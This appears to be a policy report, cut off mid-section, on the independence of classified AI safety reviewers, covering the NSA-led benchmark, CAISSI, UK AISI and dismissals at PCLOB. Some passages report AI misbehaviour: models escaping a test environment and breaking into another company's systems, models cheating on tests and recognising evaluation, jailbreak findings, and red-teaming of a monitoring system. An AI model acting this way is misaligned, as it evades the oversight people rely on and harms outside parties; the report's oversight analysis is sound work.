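# Independence of AI safety reviewers who work with classified information

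## What a reviewer with classified access does, and what independence means

An external reviewer of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person or body that examines an AI system, or how an organisation handles it, and belongs to neither the developer nor the agency using it. Some reviewers need classified information, which the state restricts by law or rule to approved people because disclosure could harm national security. Approved people hold a security clearance, which is a formal decision by the executive that they may see classified information up to a stated level. The executive is the part of the state that carries out policy, including the president or ministers, departments, armed forces and intelligence agencies.

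The executive therefore has a large say in who can review, what reviewers can see and what they can publish, and in some reviews the executive is also the one being reviewed. Reviewers of surveillance, weapons and nuclear safety have worked under this arrangement for decades, and AI reviewers are now starting to do so too.

### Testing, inspecting and reporting

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or of the organisation running it, while verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit, as the paper uses the term, does both with access to non-public information. The paper is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

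Testers usually begin by putting questions to the model through an ordinary software interface, where they see only its answers. White-box access lets them examine the model's internals, such as its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have versions without safety guardrails, to show how much harm the model could do if the guardrails failed.

Other risks lie in how a company runs its models, and a tester cannot find those by questioning a model from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts to work from inside. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and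 Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days on site at OpenAI after the company's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

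The reviewer then reports the findings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions examined, and that the record should list what the reviewer left out and how that limits the conclusion. This matters a good deal when secrecy rules decide what gets left out.

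### Why part of the work needs secrets

Much useful review needs no classified information. Reviewers need it in three areas, the first of which is threat intelligence. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the route to a harmful act as a ladder. Every hostile actor already has some of the rungs, AI can supply some more, and the rest are still missing. A test of dangerous capabilities should measure how far the model moves that actor up the ladder. The tester therefore has to know which rungs the actor already has, and for a foreign weapons programme or a state hacking group, much of that information is in intelligence files. A commentary in War on the Rocks makes a similar case for classified, threat-informed evaluations, because companies build the models while the government holds much of the knowledge about chemical,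 biological and nuclear threats.

Weapons-related tests are a second place where reviewers may need classified access, because the questions and the answer key can be secret. To judge whether a model gives correct help with a nuclear device, an examiner must know what correct help looks like. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that a memorandum from President Biden in late 2024 called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. The practice has continued under his successor. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced agreements with developers that support testing in classified environments, and noted that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards for such work. An executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence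 Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified process for benchmarking cyber capability. It has the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

Defence and intelligence agencies also use AI models. Anthropic was already offering its Claude models to US intelligence agencies in 2024, through a partnership that Axios described, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) observes that models increasingly have authorised access to classified documents and networks. In these settings the prompts, the outputs and sometimes even the system's purpose may be secret, and a reviewer without a clearance cannot examine what the model did.

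### A company's model and a government's use of AI

These needs arise in two kinds of review, one of models built by companies and the other of the government's use of AI in its own operations. Independence requires something different in each.

A reviewer of a company's model most needs to be independent of that company. Kalkar and colleagues describe how frontier developers largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public hears. Brundage and colleagues point out that paying auditors regardless of the result only partly solves the problem, because an auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on a favourable finding. A government laboratory doesn't have that worry because it takes no fee from the developer, and it can also draw on intelligence that no private auditor has.

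The same laboratory is poorly placed to review the government's own use of AI. The NSA can be an outsider when it measures a company's model for hacking skill, but not when it reviews its own use of that model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a work on how US agencies should account for their use of AI, warns that auditors based within an agency may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. It still calls for agencies to build their own capacity to evaluate AI, and suggests supplementing it with outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

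The division is imperfect. An executive branch may want a company's model to pass because it plans to buy the model or wants its national industry to lead. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce of US agencies that helps with these tests exists both to address national security concerns and to strengthen American leadership in AI innovation. Those aims are usually compatible, but a reviewer's independence matters when they conflict.

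### Five dependences

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of independence that can also be applied to classified review. Evaluators are independent when they can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure for the assessment. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. The paper examines twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint testing exercises. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. None of these cases centred on state secrets, so they apply to classified review only by analogy. But the executive supplies much of the infrastructure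 for classified review, including the secure rooms, cleared staff and intelligence, so it can have a strong influence even when it does not edit the reviewers' drafts.

That influence runs through five dependences:

- appointment and removal: who chooses the reviewer, for how long, and who can end the appointment or let it lapse
- access: who decides which files, people, systems and models the reviewer may examine
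- staff and money: who pays for the work, and who decides whether the reviewer's experts get clearances
- publication: who controls redaction, the removal of passages from a report before it goes to a wider audience
- reporting line: the person or body to whom the reviewer must deliver findings, and whether anyone has to answer them

A hypothetical case shows how a reviewer's tenure, access and resources can affect a finding. A defence ministry uses a frontier model to sort incoming intelligence reports and mark the urgent ones for human analysts. A reviewer wants to know how often the model misses an urgent report. Her term ends in five months and the minister has not said whether it will be renewed, so she puts off the awkward question of whether the ministry should have bought the system at all. The ministry gives her the model and last year's reports, but withholds those from an ongoing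 operation, which are the messiest. She had planned to run 5,000 urgent reports through the model, but she has only one cleared engineer, on loan from the ministry, and enough computing time for 400 reports.

The model misses 9 of the 400, or 2.25 per cent. For a random sample of that size, the 95 per cent confidence range for the true rate runs from about 1.2 to 4.2 per cent. At the same rate, a sample of 5,000 reports would have narrowed the range to roughly 1.9 to 2.7 per cent. The ministry's security staff then cut the figures from the public version because an adversary might learn from them how much the model misses. Their concern is reasonable, but the public version now mentions only "some errors in testing". The full report goes to the minister who bought the system and who has no duty to reply.

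Every sentence in the public version is true, and most of the decisions behind it had a respectable reason. But a reader still comes away believing that an outsider has checked the system, and cannot tell that she never saw the hardest cases. Fixing one dependence would not have fixed the others. For example, a secure seven-year term might have freed her to ask the awkward question, but it would not have addressed the 4,600 reports she never ran.

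Similar pressures arise when a company hosts the reviewer, and Charnock and colleagues propose terms to contain them. The developer should give reasons when it refuses information, and should have only a narrow right to redact. The evaluator should keep editorial control and state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. Serious concerns that stay unresolved should go to the developer's board and, if other mechanisms fail, to a government body. Most of this could carry over to classified review, but the last step is harder to apply when the government is itself under review, because that body is then part of the executive being examined. The report then needs another recipient, such as a legislature or a court, with members who are allowed to read it.

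### The older reviewers, and how far the comparison goes

AI reviewers have a short record, so most of the evidence on these dependences comes from bodies that review something else. Some are statutory reviewers, whose existence, duties and powers are set by an act of the legislature. Some are executive-housed monitors, which sit inside a department or the office of a president or prime minister and may also be statutory reviewers.

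Three of the reviewers are American. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) reviews safety at nuclear weapons sites. It describes itself as an independent organisation within the executive branch, sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, and keeps resident inspectors at sites. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads a Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions.

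Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation works part-time, sees secret material and reports on how the terrorism laws operate. The British Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how intelligence agencies, police and other public bodies use surveillance powers. Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor examines whether counter-terrorism and security laws remain necessary and proportionate. A 2010 act created the post, modelled partly on the British reviewer.

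Canada divides the work between two bodies. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examines whether security and intelligence activities across the government are lawful and reasonable. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians is made up of members of both houses with top-secret clearances, but it is part of the executive and is not a committee of Parliament.

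The comparison holds best on secrecy and power. Each of these reviewers examines, or depends on information from, a department that knows more than they do and has reasons for secrecy. Their readers often cannot see the evidence. When Britain introduced annual review of its terrorism laws in 1984, the Home Office minister Lord Elton told the House of Lords that the post called for someone whose standing would make the conclusions credible, since some of the evidence would stay secret. A reviewer of classified AI systems will have to ask readers for the same trust. Their access may be limited in similar ways too. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that in several countries the legal provisions that give oversight bodies access to classified material also withhold particular operations from them, and a model used in a live operation is an obvious candidate for exclusion.

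The kind of review used for terrorism law suits AI less well because AI systems change faster than statutes. A terrorism act stays the same until Parliament amends it, so a yearly report usually describes the law in force. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of a frontier AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Developers also replace whole models within months. If clearance and redaction take half a year, the published finding may concern a model no longer in use.

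Resources are another constraint. Britain's terrorism reviewer has no permanent staff and relies on part-time advisers, which is possible when the main work is reading papers and questioning officials. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that even a limited audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that the most demanding kinds, which are not yet feasible, could cost several million dollars a year. They expect the single most demanding kind to need government involvement and perhaps security clearances. Experts are also scarce, many hold shares in the companies they would audit, and a clearance requirement shrinks the pool further. Even outside testers who face no secrecy rules already lack access and time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that they often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on use,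 and run out of time before release.

The developer of an AI system can also restrict a reviewer's access. A reviewer of a ministry's system may need both the ministry's logs and the developer's weights, and either party can refuse to provide them. When PCLOB reviews a surveillance programme, by contrast, the government holds most of what the board needs.

DOT&E and DNFSB are closer comparisons on the technical side, since both have to judge whether complicated equipment works or is safe, but AI reviewers face two further difficulties. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus behind much of current practice for managing the risks of frontier AI, so a reviewer often has to defend the standard as well as the result. Models have also begun to cheat on tests and to recognise when they are being tested, as the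 former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, which is not a problem when testing a missile.

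## The government bodies that test frontier AI models

The United States splits the testing of frontier models between two bodies. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, leads a classified process that measures how well models can hack. CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, tests models for a wider range of risks. Britain has one main body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All three test models without a statute written for the purpose and rely on developers to provide the models voluntarily.

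| Body | Basis for its testing | Parent | Who gets results | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA-led process | Executive order of June 2026 | Defense Department, working with the Treasury and Homeland Security | Officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No regular reports; the rules are unpublished |
| CAISSI | Commerce Department decision and agreements with developers | NIST, the standards agency within Commerce | Officials and developers | Reports on models until June 2026 |
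| UK AISI | Ministers' decision and agreements with developers | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministers, officials and developers | Selected findings, some about named models |

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In the White House text, he cites his general authority under the Constitution and the laws but no statute on testing AI, so a later president can cancel the process with another order. Trump used an order in January 2025 to cancel President Biden's order on AI, which had given agencies some similar tasks, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

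Trump ordered three departments to develop, within 60 days, a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a set of scored tasks that testers use to compare models. The departments are the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA's director), and the Department of Homeland Security (through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They have to consult the president's science adviser, the Commerce Department (through the head of NIST), and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The order doesn't mention CAISI, a part of NIST that was already testing models for the government.

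The NSA's director then determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. NIST is not on that list, so the government's civilian testers have a say in the design of the benchmark but are not guaranteed one in setting the threshold.

The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model exceeds the threshold. Developers may "engage the Federal Government" to find out, but the order doesn't say which official decides. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) assumes that the NSA's director makes this decision too. That is probably right in practice, since the director sets the threshold. A developer who disagrees with the decision cannot appeal it under the order, which creates no rights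 enforceable in court.

Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This first limited release may come well before the public one. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Trump ruled out reading the order as creating a licence or permit for releasing models.

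A tester in this position has little leverage over the developer. If a company offers its model 12 days before the planned release instead of 30, the tester can ask for the other 18 days, but the order doesn't oblige the company to wait. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear what resources the benchmark will have.

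The executive has other ways to put pressure on a company, though. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the eight weeks after the order, when officials were still writing the rules. An export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model for two weeks. Roughly 100 organisations had approved access, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy suspects that the companies cooperated because resisting would have hurt them more. If so, an unfavourable finding could seriously damage a developer even though the earlier order attaches no penalty, so it matters a good deal whether the people making the finding are impartial.

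On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA, which sets the danger threshold, is therefore also likely to use models above it. The hacking ability that makes a model dangerous in a criminal's hands also makes it useful to an intelligence agency. The NSA may therefore want early access to a model for reasons that have little to do with public safety, though this doesn't mean it will misreport what it finds.

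### The case for a secret benchmark

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark. Hickok criticizes the order but accepts the main reason for doing so, which is that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits (methods of using a software flaw to break into a system) the government can detect.

For example, suppose 40 of the benchmark's 300 tasks involve flaws in the software that controls power stations. A foreign hacking unit that obtained the list would learn which of those flaws American officials know about, and could then concentrate on others. Detailed scores could also help attackers by showing which model is best at a given kind of attack, and so most worth stealing. Developers might also tune their models to a published test, which would make the scores a worse measure of what the models can do elsewhere.

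A columnist in Semafor's *View* adds that early review gives the government a head start on new capabilities for cyber attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. He admits that secret tests for medicines or cars would not inspire confidence, but he thinks the government has little to hide so far, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. If he is right, that is also a reason to show outsiders more of the methods, because criticism helps most when a test is new.

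These arguments for secrecy are strong for the tasks and the detailed scores, but weaker for the rules of the process. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government for decades published its thresholds for encryption and computer hardware but kept its assessment methods classified. This is harder to do for AI, because no single number measures how dangerous a model is the way key length measures the strength of encryption. De Mooy treats the computing power used in training as only a rough screen. But if the government published a yearly count of the models reviewed, with the length and outcome of each review, a foreign hacker would learn very little about what it can detect.

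### A framework that only participants have read

The order also called for a framework setting out how voluntary review would work. Officials went through the finished version with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

People briefed on the meetings disclosed some of the contents anyway. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This omission is odd from a security point of view, because a developer cannot recall copies of an open model the way it can withdraw a closed one after release.

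During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials reportedly asked companies for versions as close as possible to the public release. Testing a near-final version makes the findings more relevant to the released product, but leaves less time to fix a serious problem. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. This would make it harder for one official to suppress a result, but Congress would have no obvious person to question.

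Critics of the secrecy come from several political camps. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a left-right coalition wanted the text published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria or who the trusted partners were. The critics object partly because a company that knows the rules can plan a release around them, which gives it an unfair advantage over rivals that don't.

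Congress has no regular part in the process either. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The order's text mentions neither body. An executive order cannot cancel powers that the GAO holds by statute, so its auditors could still ask to examine the process. But they would have to know what to ask for, and the order does not require any agency to send them anything.

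Hickok also thought that freedom of information requests would not uncover the criteria or the results, and an early attempt suggests she was mostly right. In August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies to enforce the request (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government released 132 pages within two weeks. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly all the useful content redacted, but he did learn that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, had taken part in the discussions.

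### CAISSI

The US AI Safety Institute began under Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's new term for AI.

The centre tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to provide major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre published reports by choice, and its superiors could stop it from publishing them without breaking those agreements.

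One of the centre's public reports compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The finding was useful to buyers, and it suited an administration that wants American models to win. A harsh public report on an American company would have been better evidence of the centre's independence.

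The centre stopped publishing reports on its model reviews in June 2026. Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause them while agencies carried out the new order. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, as one of the officials responsible. The Standing is an obscure online tracker, so that detail needs better confirmation.

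Nothing in the order required the pause. Trump classified one process, which concerns cyber capabilities, and gave no instruction about the centre's publications. Officials may have worried that the centre's cyber findings would reveal something about the secret benchmark, and a pause while they resolved that would have been reasonable. But that worry would not obviously apply to tests in other fields, or justify extending a temporary pause into the winter.

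Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then OpenAI, one of the companies that the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November the centre was still not publishing its research. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on 28 October that the centre's partner Scale AI had released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. DualChem is useful to other testers, but it doesn't replace the centre's own reports on what particular models can do.

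Congress may soon press harder for an explanation. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the government's own technology, but it is still unclear what form that effort will take.

The centre is also small and has had trouble keeping a leader. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The whole budget would buy 17 to 33 limited audits of a frontier developer at the price Brundage and colleagues guessed, with nothing left for research or standards. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

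The White House has meanwhile become more involved in managing the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information on 12 October. According to that report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly, and the administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

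The Associated Press account of 8 November describes a similar but less formal arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, so the direction of the change is better established than its exact form. The form matters because a formal transfer leaves documents that Congress can request, while an informal request to keep the White House informed may leave none.

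Critics see the change as political control and fear that officials could alter or tone down findings on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons to please the technology industry. Others think that a centre closer to the president would gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could turn out to be true, because the president's advisers could easily pressure a centre that they listen to.

The centre was never independent of the executive, because the Commerce Secretary is a member of the president's cabinet. But it did have some distance from the people who make AI policy, and a parent agency known for technical measurement. Reporting directly to the White House removes much of that distance. A bigger budget, a permanent director and a return to publishing would support the more hopeful reading, but by early November the centre had none of them.

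The arrangement may already have changed again. Later in November, within weeks of the plan becoming public, Trump replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross was one of the two people the centre's officials were meant to report to.

### The Super Intelligence Force

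Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. It coordinates policy across the federal government, and its stated task is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* also lists as leaders Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. Stephen Miller replaced Susie Wiles as chief of staff during the autumn.

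The force matters to reviewers because of who leads it. Clayton is charged with keeping America ahead in AI and, as Director of National Intelligence, also oversees the NSA, which decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered. Michael's department is a customer for the same models. If the NSA wanted more time with a model and the developer wanted to beat a Chinese rival to market, Clayton's two duties would conflict.

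Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He worries that this will overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place on the force partly addresses this concern, since his commission enforces consumer protection law, and Trump also said the force would deal with consumers and public interest groups, among others. The White House says Trump has also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks of AI. That report could bring in a broader group of experts, but the president would still have chosen them.

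### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began as a government taskforce on frontier AI, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers answer for it in Parliament. No act of Parliament sets out its duties or protects its work, although there are proposals for one. It is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

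The institute's budget is much larger than CAISI's. It is roughly $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press comparison, which allows the institute to employ more specialists and do more of its own research. But the money comes through the department, so ministers can reduce it without asking Parliament to change any law on AI testing.

The institute has had close links with the security agencies from the start. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the original taskforce. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and with the defence ministry's science laboratory. In 2025 it set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. Its testers can draw on these partners' knowledge of real threats, which a purely academic group could not do. But the institute has a degree of separation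 from the security agencies that the American process lacks, because a civilian department is in charge of it and GCHQ does not set its thresholds.

In early 2024 the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and would publish only some of its results. It would leave commercial secrets, sensitive findings and national security matters out of public reports. Defenders of the American benchmark give much the same reasons for withholding information, but the institute has also published regularly.

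In May 2024 the institute reported on five leading models without naming them. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but readers could not tell which company's safeguards were weakest. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published a joint test of a named model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that testers could routinely get past its safeguards. Their joint report on OpenAI's o1, published in December, found that o1 performed about as well as comparable models overall but solved some cryptography tasks that the others could not.

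These reports gave the public information about named products, including some that was unwelcome to the developer. But an outsider cannot tell whether a missing result was dull, commercially sensitive or alarming. The institute also needs the same companies to give it their next models, which is a reason to avoid surprising them in public. Its reports have no more legal protection than CAISI's had, so a British minister could stop them without changing the law.

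## Who appoints the reviewer, who can dismiss them, and what happens when the seat is empty

No law specifies who must lead CAISI or UK AISI, or the grounds for dismissing that person. Longer-established reviewers of surveillance and terrorism law have such rules, which can serve as an analogy.

### Choosing and renewing a reviewer

Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 requires the Home Secretary to appoint a person to review the terrorism laws. It sets no qualifications, length of term or grounds for dismissal. In practice, Home Secretaries have appointed reviewers for renewable terms of about three years. The Home Secretary, who is responsible for terrorism policy, therefore decides whether the reviewer keeps the post.

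The reviewers' other careers have offset some of this pressure. Recent reviewers have been senior barristers, who can return to their practices if a minister declines to renew their appointments. An AI expert may have an equally good job to go to, but it could well be at a company whose models she has tested.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives the Investigatory Powers Commissioner more protection. The Prime Minister appoints the commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge recommended jointly by the Lord Chancellor (a minister) and the most senior judges of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. The term is three years and can be renewed on the same joint recommendation. The Prime Minister needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament to dismiss a commissioner mid-term, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence.

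Australia's rules fall between the two. Under the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010, the Governor-General appoints the monitor for up to three years on the government's advice. The government must first consult the Leader of the Opposition, who can object before the choice is final but cannot veto it. The Governor-General can dismiss a monitor for misbehaviour, incapacity, or a few technical reasons such as bankruptcy, but not for writing a critical report.

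| Reviewer | Who chooses | Term | Dismissal during the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK terrorism reviewer | Home Secretary | None in the act; about three years in practice, renewable | No rule in the act |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Prime Minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor | Three years, renewable | Both Houses must approve, with narrow exceptions |
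| Australian monitor | Governor-General on the government's advice, after consulting the opposition | Up to three years | Misbehaviour, incapacity or a few technical grounds |
| PCLOB member | President, with Senate approval | Six years, renewable | No rule in the statute; the courts are still deciding |

A reviewer with a renewable term is under the most pressure near its end. If she starts to worry about renewal a year before her term expires, she worries for a third of a three-year term but only a sixth of a six-year one. A single long, non-renewable term removes this worry, but it also forces out an experienced reviewer, who is hard to replace in a field with so few experts. Britain's rule is a compromise, because the government can renew the commissioner's term only with the judges' support.

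PCLOB members face a weaker version of the same pressure after their terms end. A member may stay for up to one more year or until a successor takes over, whichever comes first. This keeps the seat filled, but the president can cut the extra year short by getting the Senate to confirm a replacement.

### How PCLOB left the White House

The 2004 act that created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) originally placed it in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that directly supports the president. The president chose all five members, three of them without Senate approval. They had no fixed term, and he could dismiss them for any reason.

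Lanny Davis, one of the original members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, resigned over White House edits to the board's first annual report (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Davis told Congress in July 2007 that independent oversight was impossible while the White House treated the members as part of its staff.

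The following month Congress made the board an independent agency within the executive branch. The Senate now had to approve all five members, and no more than three could belong to the same party. Congress introduced a six-year term and deleted the clauses that had members serve at the president's pleasure and placed the board under his general supervision. But it did not add a clause limiting the grounds for dismissal, which became important eighteen years later.

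### The dismissals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and the White House dismissed them. It also fired a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join the lawsuit that followed, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Trump had nominated both LeBlanc and Felten in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

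Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the two members in May 2025. He accepted that the statute does not expressly limit dismissal, but concluded from the board's structure and function that Congress had intended a limit. Without one, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

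The D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's order on 1 July 2025 while the appeal continued, because three judges thought the government was likely to win (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). They reasoned that the president can dismiss PCLOB's members by default, because the board is part of the executive branch and its members answer only to him. Congress can change that default only in very clear language, if at all, and the board's statute contains none. Courts have occasionally inferred a limit that Congress did not write down, but only for bodies that decide legal cases, whereas PCLOB analyses what the executive does and gives advice.

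The board's lack of power therefore weakened its members' case. The judges also rejected the argument that the dismissals would leave the board without a quorum, because the Supreme Court had let dismissals at two other agencies stand for the time being despite similar arguments.

Later that month, the full D.C. Circuit declined to reconsider the suspension. In October 2025 the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a related case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

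The appeals court heard the argument on 17 November 2026. According to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, the members' lawyer argued that Congress had signalled that it wanted the board to be independent of the president when it moved the board out of the Executive Office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute. That is a reasonable reading of what Congress intended in 2007, but it may not meet the July panel's demand for very clear language. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, warned that the outcome could affect other agencies too.

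The court has not yet ruled. By the time of the argument, LeBlanc and Felten had been out of office for about 22 months, roughly 30 per cent of a six-year term, and the president will have had that time without them even if they win.

### Trump v. Slaughter

While the PCLOB case was on hold, the Supreme Court considered a case in which the law did clearly limit the president's power to dismiss officials. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

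Slaughter sued and lost. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on dismissal violates the Constitution.

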